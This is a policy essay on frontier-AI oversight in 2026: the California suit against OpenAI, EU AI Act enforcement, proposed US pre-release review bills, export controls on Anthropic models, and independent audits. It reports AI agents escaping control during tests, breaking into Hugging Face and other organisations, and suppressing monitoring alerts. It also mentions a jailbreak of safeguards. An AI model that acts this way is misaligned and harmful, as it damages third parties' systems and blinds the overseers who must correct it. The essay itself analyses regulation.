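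California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

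None of the main news accounts reports a claim under SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can enforce it. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. But SB 53's duty to report incidents is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, and an AI system could break into several companies without triggering it. The law treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The closest alternative category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the state would also have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

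Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholders for parties the state may name later. The total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, and if each counted once, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. The court orders he seeks would probably affect the company more than either penalty.

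According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Supporters of disclosure want company statements to have this kind of legal consequence. Supporters of voluntary testing could use the same facts to support their own view, since a company that sees its reports quoted in a lawsuit may write the next one more cautiously. A duty to report limits how much the company can leave out, but only on the subjects the duty covers.

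OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He added that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim.

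### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products. Of these models, those with "systemic risk" face the strictest duties. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

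Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

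SB 53 largely holds a company to a standard that it wrote itself, whereas a European provider has to meet an outside standard, the state of the art across the whole field. If most developers ran careful trials with novices and one relied on a multiple-choice quiz, the AI Office could argue that this developer had broken the law, even if it had promised nothing better in its own framework.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly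 after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through the provider's API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 covers fines. A provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (its total revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies if it fails to answer a request for information or refuses the access that the Commission needs for an evaluation. With annual turnover *T*, the largest possible fine is

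max(€15 million, 0.03 × *T*).

The two amounts are equal when *T* is €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is the fixed €15 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine any company less than €15 million.

A large developer therefore risks far more money in Europe than in California or New York. The power to demand access to a model may be even more useful, since CAISI and UK AISI can only request access.

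### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to carry out an adequate evaluation, but companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were also on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. (The Commission's list of more than 180 signatories, from summer 2026, belongs to a different code on labelling AI-generated content.)

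The safety chapter goes beyond the text of Article 55 by calling for independent external evaluators. A signatory must have qualified outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate a model for systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. That company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

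The first exception makes sense for minor updates, and it shouldn't apply to a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. But the company makes the comparison, partly using its own tests. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from halting every release. It could also reward a company for defining "qualified" so narrowly that no evaluator meets the definition, although the AI Office could challenge that.

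Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes a stronger duty. She told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself obliges companies to use outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation but does not say who must perform it, and the Act's preamble mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. No court has decided whether external testing is required. Meta, which declined to sign the Code, could reasonably argue that the law allows it to do all the testing itself, and the AI Office could reply that external evaluation has become part of the state of the art.

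The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. For a test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack, it might mean several weeks with a version that doesn't refuse such requests. A company might instead offer the public version for a few days and call that appropriate. Researchers have proposed defined levels of technical access to make the requirement more specific.

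The AI Office has started asking similar questions about embedded evaluations, a more demanding arrangement in which outsiders get "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who would qualify, how long they should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, what they could publish, and on what grounds a company could remove or delay their findings. Until the AI Office settles what access it expects, two signatories can both claim to comply while giving their evaluators very different levels of access.

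### European enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had prepared for its new role before 2 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). It had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, had a panel of 60 independent experts to draw on, and had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

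The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers and says he saw the Office's approach first-hand, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In Mätzler's experience, the Office had been very cooperative before August but now expected providers to have their documents ready.

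In September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need these environments to use Article 92 on a model that is good at breaking out of sealed networks.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. In the autumn, the Commission asked both companies about their incidents that summer. Virkkunen said in early November that the Commission had just sent more specific questions about how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models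 are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine under these rules or a model evaluation under Article 92.

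Any formal case will probably have to address whether the AI Act covers internal testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, some legal experts think the Act does not apply. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

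*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among the Commission's new powers. But if the exclusion for testing is as broad as the companies might argue, the Commission could have trouble demanding a model that a developer uses only internally. SB 53, despite its weaknesses, expressly covers internal use, although the state receives only the company's summary.

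### Can a company choose tests that it will pass?

Critics of disclosure laws say that a company can comply fully and still tell the public very little. In the biology example, the company could pick a laboratory procedure so easy that most novices succeed without the model, which would leave little room to detect any uplift. It could recruit ten people instead of 80 and report no significant difference. It could put little effort into elicitation, or set its threshold at 40 points. Each of these reports could be accurate, so a law against false statements would not prohibit them.

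A penalty for breaking one's own framework may even make this worse. The Attorney General can enforce a company's promise to act at 15 points much more easily than a promise to "take appropriate measures if risks are significant." A lawyer would therefore probably recommend the vaguer promise, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of precision that would rule it out.

Europe has a similar problem. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories don't reject the duty to self-assess, but they want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market.

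Supporters of disclosure reply that a company that publishes a poor test can be criticised for choosing it. If four developers report trials with novices and a fifth reports a quiz, biologists, journalists and customers can ask why. This is partly right, but outsiders need enough detail to recognise the weak test. California and New York ask for summaries, and both allow companies to remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security. A company has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the original for five years, which helps an investigator more than an ordinary reader.

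The better reply is that a regulator can check a company's report. On paper, the EU's system answers much of the objection this way. Article 55 sets an outside standard, Article 91 lets the Commission obtain the company's records, and Article 92 lets it run a better test if it doubts the company's. How well this works will depend on whether the Commission has enough staff and secure facilities, which it has yet to show. New York's office could at least demand more detail in the reports. California's answer is the weakest. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, three months after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, but a subpoena can only obtain records of tests that a company chose to run.

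The summer's incidents also raise doubt about the main premise of this position, that the company knows its model best. Virkkunen told journalists that companies report incidents to the AI Office but are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. Companies still know far more than outsiders about how they trained a model and how it scored. But if agents can suppress the alerts that are supposed to reveal their behaviour, as OpenAI reported of its own, a company may file an honest report that is wrong. Higher penalties for false statements would not prevent such errors. Someone independent would have to examine the model or the company's monitoring, and neither of the two state laws assigns anyone to do so.

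## The case for government review before a model is released

Under both California's and New York's laws, a company can release a model that no outsider has examined. Supporters of government review want a federal agency to test the most capable models first, and some want it to be able to delay a release or attach conditions. Two bills in Congress would set up such a system. China already requires a security assessment for public AI services, although the assessment covers different dangers. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models offline without any evaluation statute.

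### Why government, and why before release

Supporters of review first point to the government's access to classified information, such as which power grid weaknesses hostile states have already found. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sponsors one of the bills, says outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

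Classified testing can be voluntary, though, as CAISI's agreements show. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write voluntary classified evaluations into law.

The case for making review mandatory depends on the possibility that some companies will refuse to take part voluntarily. Rep. Josh Gottheimer made this point in a June 2026 press release, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*. He credited "good actors" with working quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, but argued that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". A voluntary scheme will tend to test the companies that are already most worried about what the tests might find.

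The case for testing before release is that a danger discovered later may be discovered too late to prevent harm. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off, though an attacker may have used it by then. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people will have copied them and nobody can take them back. If the company in the biology example had published its weights and a government team had measured the same 20-point uplift a week later, the team could have warned people but could not have taken the model away from novices who had already downloaded it.

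Such proposals predate Mythos. A 2024 Senate bill, now defunct, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and prohibited companies from deploying risky models (AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). But Mythos led the administration to consider the idea. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among senior officials after April 2026, including talk of a mandatory system like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. In May, an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a milder version that would require companies to pass a review to be eligible for government contracts (CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). Companies that sell mainly to consumers would have little reason to comply.

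### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and formally introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes it, the process would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
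2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after substantial modifications, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for its deployment.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. One extension of 30 days is possible.
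4. The developer generally has to implement the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
5. If the government doesn't complete the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The first period ends on 31 March and the extension on 30 April. If the NSA recommends a stronger filter by then, the developer has to add it, so a "recommendation" under this bill is close to an order. CAISI can only suggest the filter. If the NSA has not finished by 30 April, the developer can release the model on 1 May.

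Release by default protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it also means that the NSA's staffing limits the quality of the review. If six developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have 24 reviews to do. It would have about two under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about four if each took 60. Even a few reviews at once could be hard to finish in time, because recruiting 80 novices and running them through a laboratory trial could easily take more than a month. The NSA would need to have its volunteers, laboratories and comparison group ready before the model arrived, or else rely on quicker, less informative tests. An agency running out of time might also recommend sweeping restrictions to avoid letting a model through untested.

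Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would apply them, which partly addresses Mingyan Liu's objection to the NSA's double role under Executive Order 14409. Until those regulations exist, nobody can say how many models the bill would cover.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Department of Energy responsible for reviewing AI models before release. The department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does national security research. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the details.

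The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that California and New York use. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but it also makes the threshold slow to change when developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

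Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to start a testing programme, with some tests classified. The list of dangers is much longer than in Gottheimer's bill. It includes loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign adversaries using AI as a weapon, "scheming behavior" (roughly, a model's pursuit of hidden aims), and serious harm to civil liberties and to competition. A hacking test can have a clear result, such as whether the model got into the network, but it is hard to imagine an equally clear test, before release, of whether a model will erode competition.

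Developers would have to provide the model's code, training data, weights, architecture and other technical materials on request. The department's testers could then do their own elicitation and check whether test questions had leaked into the training data. The red-teaming would have to be at least as strong as the attacks testers expect from real users. The department would also arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible.

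A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model in interstate or foreign commerce, including by publishing the weights. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update, this is enough to stop a large company from treating the fine as a cost of doing business. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate, because a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and would lose less than 2% of it to the fine. A court order enforcing the ban would deter such a company more than the minimum fine would.

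The two bills also differ in what happens after a bad result. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer would have to take part in the programme and would receive a formal risk report from the department, but it could apparently then release the model even if the result was bad. The programme is meant to help Congress decide what permanent rules to write. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for lasting oversight, covering standards, certification and licensing, and update it every year. The department would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

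Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says testing before deployment is important but "not enough". He wants lawmakers to pair it with a system for reporting harm after release, so that the government can respond to problems the tests missed. The bill's annual updates to Congress would only partly do this.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The House referred Gottheimer's to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee in 2025, and it appears to have gone no further. Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

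The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the president has ruled out mandatory preclearance and could veto a review bill. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would be 31 and 11 votes short even if none of their members defected. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also sees openings in the bipartisan interest in AI safety, but it calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

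### China's security assessments

China has required some AI services to undergo a security assessment since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider must assess the service itself or hire an outside body to do so, and must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then review the filing.

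TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains what to test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. The provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

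These pass marks suit a test of everyday content. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude or biased. But if even one of them were a working recipe for a nerve agent, a 90% score would not make the model safe.

The Chinese document directs providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself. But it sets no test or threshold for any of these, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass if it answered the political questions correctly. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can use a dangerous model internally without an assessment.

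China's experience shows that a government can require a check while its companies keep releasing competitive models. It is weaker evidence that reviews for dangerous capabilities would burden companies as little, because asking a chatbot 1,000 questions costs far less than running a laboratory trial or a simulated attack on a network.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The US government has shown that it can block a model without a review law. On 12 June 2026, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable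 way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

Amazon had told the government about a way around the models' safeguards, and the administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter itself cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen showed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".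 Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government never published its evidence.

The Commerce Department reversed itself in stages. On 26 June, Secretary Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models".

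Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic also claimed that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the order.

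That month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The administration later approved the release. OpenAI called the reviews unsustainable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

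### What a statute would change

Both cases suggest that the United States doesn't have to choose between voluntary testing and a government power to block models, because the government already has that power. It has no rule setting out which models it may stop, what evidence it needs, how long it may stop them, and how a company can challenge the decision.

The law behind the June letter wasn't written for this purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis, in particular a power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a different section of the same act, on emerging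 technologies. Both sections control who may receive a technology, which is why an order about a weak safeguard depended on users' nationality, even though an American criminal could exploit the same weakness.

Just Security considers the order's breadth unprecedented and argues that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have only "one-off, private directives" to rely on. Such directives invite suspicion. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers wondered whether the government was singling the company out. A published standard would make it easier to tell whether a decision was based on security or on hostility toward a company.

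Opponents of mandatory review can draw the opposite lesson and argue that if an administration will use an export law to punish a company it dislikes, Congress should hesitate to give it a licensing system as well. A deadline and release by default only partly address this serious worry, since an agency could still issue unreasonable recommendations on time. Anthropic still wants a statute. In June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

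Neither bill would necessarily have prevented the June episode. Anthropic says it tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations in the weeks before Fable's launch, but the technique still came to light. Gottheimer's bill requires a new review after a substantial modification, but discovering a jailbreak doesn't modify the model. Some emergency power would therefore still be useful, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, an audit bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model posing "an imminent catastrophic risk". Congress would also have to say whether passing a review protects a company from a surprise export order. Otherwise a developer could wait 60 days, follow every recommendation and still receive an order from the Commerce Department the next day.

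### How much would a review delay cost?

The main objection to review is that AI moves too fast for it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer's answer that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". But a full review would last 60 days, which is a long time in this industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the median model to top that index has held the lead for about 49 days, less time than the full review would take. Even the basic 30-day review would take up about 60% of that lead.

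The comparison exaggerates the commercial loss if every competitor faces the same delay. Suppose developer A finishes a model on day 0 and developer B finishes a better one on day 49. Without reviews, A leads for 49 days. If both undergo a 60-day review, A releases on day 60 and B on day 109. Customers get each model two months later, but A still leads for 49 days.

Unequal delays do more damage. If A's review takes 60 days and B's takes 30, B releases on day 79 and A's lead shrinks to 19 days. If B is a foreign company that faces no review, it releases on day 49 and A never leads. A review law would therefore need consistent timing as well as a maximum, and it would still leave American developers worse off against any foreign rival it didn't cover.

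Delay can also harm security. Axios reports that the loss of Mythos weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, who had been using it for defence. A reviewer could limit the damage by giving trusted defenders the model first, as the executive order envisages, though the government would then again be choosing the developer's customers.

The best reply to the concern about delay is that testing can start during development. Companies already spend weeks on safety tests between finishing a model and releasing it, and a government review can run at the same time. If the developer that submits its model on 1 March had planned to release it on 15 April after its own tests, a 30-day NSA review would finish on 31 March and would not delay the release. A full 60-day review would finish on 30 April and delay the release by only 15 days.

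Early testing can miss capabilities that a model later gains from further training or better tools, and testers can't attack safeguards that the company hasn't built yet. It would probably be sensible to start the slow capability tests on an early version, then use a shorter period at the end to test the safeguards and repeat the most worrying tests. Starting early would also give the government a chance to find dangers that arise before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when a review scheduled around a launch date might not have begun.

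## The case for compulsory audits by independent private bodies

A government review before release covers one model at one moment. Supporters of compulsory audits want outsiders to examine the whole company at regular intervals, including the models it uses only internally and how its managers make decisions. Private organisations would do the audits, and government would decide which of them are qualified. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits from 2028, and California has a new law on recognising auditors. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and license the auditors of the largest developers.

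### Why private auditors, and why a duty to hire them

A government agency hiring an expert in network attacks has to compete with AI companies while paying a civil service salary. The sponsors of the federal proposal evidently worry about this. Their first draft would have let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the usual federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A private auditor can already pay what it likes and pass the cost on to the company it audits. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that private specialists bring expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives.

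Private auditors could also change their methods more quickly. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verification, praises the FRONTIER Act because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Lawmakers would set the goal, and auditors could drop a discredited test without waiting for an agency to write a new rule. Fathom isn't neutral, though. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of its staff claims that he and his colleagues developed the idea. Competition for clients could make auditors lenient, because the companies they audit choose and pay them.

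The argument for making audits compulsory is that an audit costs money and exposes secrets, so a company that refuses one gains an advantage over a company that agrees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the weakest. An audit law would make it illegal for a company to go without an audit, whereas California's SB 53 lets a company report that it used no outside evaluators, and the White House accord's promise of external auditors has no legal force.

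### What an auditor can conclude at each level

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes in detail what these audits should involve. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if companies adopted its proposals.

The paper defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor should cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. She should also examine the company's practices, not only its model, because a company with a well-behaved model can still have poor computer security or a manager who ignores test results.

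Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The biology example can illustrate the levels. The company's rule required stronger safeguards at an uplift of 15 points, and its trial measured 20 points.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. She could conclude that the published result matches the records the company gave her. She could not tell whether the company had run a second trial and left it out.
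- AAL-2 gives her more non-public information, makes her less dependent on the company's statements and has her assess risk across the whole company. She could interview the staff who ran the trial, read the records of the release decision, and conclude whether managers had really applied the 15-point rule.
- AAL-3 lies between this and full protection against deception. As the levels rise, the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At this level she might check the trial data directly and look for similar problems elsewhere in the company, but a determined company could still deceive her.
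- AAL-4 lets her rule out deception serious enough to affect her conclusions. She could state that the company had not hidden a worse trial or a more dangerous model. To do that, she would probably need a reliable account of how the company had used its computers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, either technically or organisationally. Auditors therefore could not currently comply with a law that required them to certify that a company had hidden nothing.

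An audit can also go out of date within days if the company retrains its model. The paper proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. It also proposes combining periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of things that change daily. An annual audit would provide only the periodic reviews.

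To increase adoption, the paper suggests that governments write audits into their purchasing rules and settle what insurers may exclude, but it does not recommend a general legal duty. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the law's most significant departure from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act otherwise resembles them closely, using the same computing threshold and applying its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to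 publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that has 90 days to hire an auditor.

Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and the group Secure AI.

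Illinois does not license auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

### One audit cycle

Suppose the company in the biology example had revenue of $600 million in 2027. At the start of 2028 it publishes a framework containing its 15-point rule. In the spring it releases the model without stronger safeguards, despite the 20-point result.

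In June the company hires an auditing firm of its choice, which no state official has to approve. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. She can compare the public report with the original trial records. The company may require her to read them on its premises and restrict the notes and copies she makes.

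The access clause refers to "materials" and doesn't mention staff or systems, so it is less clear whether she can run the model herself or question the scientists who ran the trial. She could argue that she needs both to do a competent audit, but a company that wanted to limit her access could reasonably argue from the clause's wording that it only has to provide documents.

The auditor finds that the company broke its rule. Her report must describe the breach and the company's reasons, and include any recommendations for complying better. She must also assess the company's internal controls, explain her methods, disclose any conflicts of interest and sign the report. She delivers it on 1 September.

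By 1 October, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company decides what to redact, on much the same grounds as in California and New York. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, so the company may be the only reader of the full report. The Attorney General could presumably seek the rest in a lawsuit.

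The company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But the act penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The company could add the promised safeguards or, as in California, loosen its rule and explain the change afterwards. Loosening the rule would not excuse the original breach, but the next auditor would apply the new rule.

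If the company had set its threshold at 40 points from the beginning, the auditor would have found no breach. Illinois asks the auditor to check compliance with the act, which lets each company define its own thresholds. A company that carefully follows a weak framework could therefore get a better report than one that breaks a strict framework once.

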